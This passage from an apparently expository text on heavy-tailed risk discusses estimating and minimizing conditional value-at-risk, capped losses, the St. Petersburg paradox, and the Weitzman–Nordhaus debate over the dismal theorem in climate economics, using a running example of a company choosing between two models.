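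In the two-valued example, the worst 1 percent of cases includes all the catastrophes, which make up a hundredth of it. The 99 percent CVaR is therefore

(0.0001 × 1,000,000 + 0.0099 × 1) / 0.01 ≈ 10,001.

CVaR also changes smoothly where a quantile jumps. If the probability of a catastrophe rises from 0.9 to 1.1 in 10,000, the 99.99 percent quantile jumps from 1 dollar to a million, while the CVaR at that level rises from 900,000 dollars to a million.

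To estimate the 99 percent CVaR from 10,000 actions, the company averages the 100 largest losses. The estimate is 1 if the review contains no catastrophe, 10,001 if it contains one and 20,001 if it contains two. The company learns no more from this estimate than from the sample average, since the estimate is always 1 plus 100 times the amount by which that average exceeds 1.

For Pareto losses, CVaR is harder to estimate than the mean. The losses beyond the quantile follow a Pareto law with the same α, but a sample of n losses contains only about n(1 − q) of them. With α = 1.5, the relative error of an average shrinks as the inverse cube root of the number of losses, so averaging the worst 100 of 10,000 losses instead of all of them makes the error about 4.6 times as large. Estimating the 99 percent CVaR as accurately as the mean takes about 100 times as many actions.

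Prashanth and colleagues reduce the influence of extreme losses by truncation. Their estimator adds up the losses above the sample quantile but below a threshold, and divides by n(1 − q). The threshold for the i-th loss is the usual one for a truncated mean of i losses, so the analyst again has to supply a limit B on the expected value of |X|^(1+ε), for some ε above 0 and up to 1. The guarantee therefore requires more than a finite mean. With high probability, the error is at most of the same order as a truncated mean's error divided by 1 − q.

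Holland and Haress use half of the sample to estimate the quantile. In the other half, they set every loss below that quantile to zero, apply a robust estimator of the mean such as median-of-means or Catoni's, and divide the result by 1 − q. The method requires a finite variance and a distribution that is neither too flat nor too steep around the quantile.

Both methods share the weakness of the robust means they use. The theorems assume a continuous distribution, so suppose the ordinary losses in the two-valued example vary slightly around 1 dollar. In a review of 10,000 actions at δ = 0.01, the truncated estimator returns about 1 instead of 10,001. The median-of-means version of the second method does the same in 99 percent of such reviews.

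### Choosing a model by its CVaR

A useful formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, turns CVaR into something a training algorithm can minimize. CVaR is the smallest value, over all numbers θ, of

θ + (expected excess of the loss over θ) / (1 − q),

where the excess is zero for losses below θ. The quantile is a value of θ that achieves this minimum. The algorithm can therefore adjust θ together with the model's parameters, without computing the quantile first.

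Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, bound the error of choosing a model this way. They truncate losses at (Bn)^(1/(1+ε)), where B now limits the moment for every candidate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's CVaR exceeds the best one's by at most

C × B^(1/(1+ε)) × n^(−ε/(1+ε)) / (1 − q),

plus a term that grows with the variety of candidates. Here C = 1/ε + √(8 log(1/δ)) + (2/3) log(1/δ), which is about 10 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.01.

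For models A and B, this bound is about 101,000 dollars after 10,000 actions, although model B's CVaR is only 10,001 dollars. Even without the term for the variety of candidates, the company would need about a million actions before the guarantee excluded model B. Better constants would help, but no method can avoid the factor of 1/(1 − q) in general, because if an unseen catastrophe has a probability below 1 − q, each dollar it adds to the mean adds about 1/(1 − q) dollars to CVaR.

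Mulumudi and colleagues also combine truncation with median-of-means to handle corrupted records. If a share c of the records is corrupt and the variance is finite, the error includes a term proportional to √(cB)/(1 − q), which more data cannot reduce. They concede that their search procedure is feasible only for models with few parameters.

For any r between 1 and 2, they also construct two candidates whose losses come from a distribution with a finite r-th moment but no finite higher moments. One candidate has a strictly lower CVaR, yet adding or deleting a single record can reverse the choice between them with a probability that falls only about as fast as n^(−(r−1)), apart from logarithmic factors. The company's problem is worse at realistic sample sizes. In 37 percent of reviews of 10,000 actions each, model B's record contains exactly one catastrophe, and deleting it would make the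 company switch from model A to model B.

### Capped losses

The company can also count every loss above a cap c as c, then average the losses. This capped mean is finite for every distribution, and its standard error is at most c/(2√n). For Pareto losses with α = 0.8 and a cap of 10,000 dollars, the capped mean is about 28, and reviewing 10,000 actions gives an estimate of it with a standard error of about 3.

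A fixed cap treats all losses above it as equally bad. For model B, the capped mean is 0.9999 + 0.0001 × c, which reaches model A's 2 dollars at a cap of 10,001. The cap therefore decides which model looks better:

| Target | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 percent quantile | 2 | 1 | B |
| 99.999 percent quantile | 2 | 1,000,000 | A |
| 99 percent CVaR | 2 | 10,001 | A |
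| Mean with losses capped at 1,000 | 2 | 1.10 | B |
| Mean with losses capped at 100,000 | 2 | 11 | A |
| Expected loss | 2 | 101 | A |

These are the true values. If the review contains no catastrophe, the usual estimate of every target in the model B column is 1, so none of the substitutes corrects for its absence.

Sometimes a loss really does have a maximum. A company with 5 million dollars in assets can't lose more than that itself, so a cap of 5 million describes its own losses correctly. But the cap leaves out whatever customers lose beyond that amount, which a regulator might reasonably want to count.

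### The St. Petersburg game

A cap is a simple example of a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome before averaging. The St. Petersburg game is the classic example of why one may be necessary. A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and receives 2^j dollars if that happens on toss j. Each possible j adds 2^(−j) × 2^j = 1 dollar to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. If the player values a payoff by its logarithm, the expected utility is 2 log 2, the same as for receiving 4 dollars for certain.

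The expected logarithm is finite only for games whose payoffs don't grow too fast. If the payoff is e^(2^j), the expected logarithm is infinite as well. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, cites Menger's 1934 result that a version of the paradox exists for every unbounded utility function.

A concave utility gives each further dollar of gain less value, but harms need a different kind of limit because the same curvature makes each further dollar of loss count for more. With logarithmic utility, losing everything is infinitely bad. Arrow showed in 1974 that a concave, increasing utility has a finite expected value for every gamble with a finite expected payoff, provided that the utility is bounded below. Choosing that bound requires deciding how bad the worst outcome is.

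### The dismal theorem

An expected loss can also be infinite because the analyst doesn't know how widely losses vary. Suppose the logarithm of a loss in dollars follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The expected loss is e^(σ²/2) dollars, which is finite for every σ. It is about $7.40 for σ = 2, about $268,000 for σ = 5 and more than $10²¹ for σ = 10.

If the analyst doesn't know σ, the expected loss is the average of these figures over the possible values of σ, each weighted by its probability given the data. A common prior probability for an unknown scale falls like a power of σ. After n observations, the probability of a large σ falls like a higher power, but e^(σ²/2) grows faster than any power, so the expected loss is infinite however large n is.

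Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, applied this reasoning to the world's consumption C about two centuries from now. He asked how much consumption people today should give up to provide one extra guaranteed unit then. Under a standard utility function with risk aversion ρ, the answer is proportional to the expected value of C^(−ρ), and C^(−ρ) is very large when C is close to zero. If log C is normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ, this expectation is finite. If people have to infer σ from data, log C has a power-law tail and the expectation is infinite.

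Weitzman keeps the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he links to how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. With ρ = 2, this floor is about 1 percent of present consumption if a statistical life is worth 100 years of consumption, and 0.1 percent if it is worth 1,000 years. His "dismal theorem" states that, under mild conditions, the answer grows without limit as the floor approaches zero, whatever the shape of the underlying distribution.

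The company faces the same problem if it has priced only ten losses. Suppose it knows that their logarithms centre on 0 and observes a standard deviation of 2. If that were the true σ, the expected loss would be 7.4 dollars, and any cap of 10,000 dollars or more would hardly change it. If the company has to infer σ from the ten losses, the expected loss is about 22 dollars with a cap of 10,000, 70 with a cap of a million and 61,000 with a cap of a trillion. With 1,000 losses, the expected loss stays close to 7.4 dollars for all three caps. So for a given cap, enough data solve the problem, provided the bell curve describes the far tail.

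### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, used the term "strong tail dominance" for cases in which the answer keeps changing as the analysis includes ever rarer events. For example, if a building code based on the 100-year earthquake requires houses to stand 100 metres from a fault, then under strong tail dominance the required distance would never settle as the analysis was repeated for 1,000-year, 10,000-year and still rarer earthquakes.

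Nordhaus argued that a heavy tail alone does not produce this. Suppose the probability that consumption C falls below c is proportional to c^a for small c. Then 1/C has tail index a, and the expected value of C^(−ρ) is finite if ρ is below a. Nordhaus examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for all large declines and 2.4 for declines of more than 70 percent. Nordhaus wrote that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would require a risk aversion of at least 4, which is more than economists normally observe.

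This margin looks too large. Nordhaus's condition uses the exponent of the density, which is a − 1, whereas the estimates appear to describe the cumulative probability. If so, an exponent of 3 requires a risk aversion of only 3, and the estimate for the most severe declines is barely above Weitzman's value of 2. That estimate has a standard error of 0.75, which Nordhaus says is too low because the periods overlap. Past recessions and wars are also doubtful evidence about a climate outside human experience.

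Nordhaus also objected to the utility function, which treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. It implies that society should spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it hits the Earth. Real societies accept such risks when prevention is extremely expensive. He also argued that the uncertain quantity may have a known limit. Ice cores show how temperature and carbon dioxide moved together over 400,000 years, and a simple regression on these data gives about 11°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus treated this figure as an upper limit because warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the regression overstates the gas's effect on temperature.

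Finally, the theorem doesn't involve a choice between policies. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts might make the expected loss infinite without affecting which policy is best. Likewise, a catastrophe that is equally likely under both models doesn't help the company choose between them.

### Weitzman's answer and later critics

Weitzman (2009) replied to the first version of these arguments in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He wrote that anyone can remove the infinity, but the result depends on how they do it. Assuming a maximum temperature does not limit the harm, because several formulas for climate damage fit the estimates economists have for modest warming but give enormously different harms at high temperatures. Weitzman argued that Nordhaus's conclusions also depend on such choices, and advised economists to report results under many assumptions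 instead of abandoning cost-benefit analysis.

Millner sorts the later criticisms by whether they concern policy, the probabilities or the utility function. On policy, Karp argued, as did Horowitz and Lange, that an infinite value for the first unit transferred to the future implies only that people should transfer more than a tiny amount. The best transfer can still be much less than everything they have. Millner accepts this if a transfer is certain to arrive, but climate policy only changes the odds of a catastrophe.

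Millner's example assumes that consumption falls like T^(−γ) as warming T grows, and that T has tail index α. With ρ above 1, expected utility is finite only if α is greater than γ(ρ − 1). If γ is 2, as in Nordhaus's climate model, and α is 1, as in a simple model of climate feedbacks, ρ must be below 1.5 for expected utility to be finite. At Weitzman's value of ρ = 2, expected utility is infinitely negative under every policy if no policy makes the tail lighter.

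Costello and others showed that an upper limit on temperature removes the infinity. Millner agrees that warming by any given date may be limited, because a more sensitive climate takes longer to respond. But if consumption reaches zero at some attainable temperature, the infinity returns. Millner also notes that the power-law prior is a choice. Another standard way of expressing ignorance leads to an exponential prior, which Millner says makes the tail thin. For logarithms that follow a bell curve, an exponential prior does not remove the infinity, because e^(σ²/2) grows faster than any exponential prior falls. To remove it, the probability of a large σ has to fall at least about as fast as a bell curve's tail, or σ needs a known upper limit.

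Millner finds the criticism of the utility function the most convincing. A modified function with an extra parameter ν gives zero consumption a finite value. In one heavy-tailed example, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes above 1. Millner also cites a theorem by Chichilnisky that, with a bounded utility, the ranking of two policies doesn't depend on events below some small probability, which varies with the policies and the bound. With losses capped at 100,000 dollars, a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 10,000 still decides the choice between models A and B.

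Somebody still has to set the bound, and asking individuals may not settle it. Millner gives an example in which each person's utility is bounded but people differ in risk aversion. The sum of their utilities can be infinitely negative even at a positive level of consumption, because a tiny, extremely risk-averse minority dominates it.
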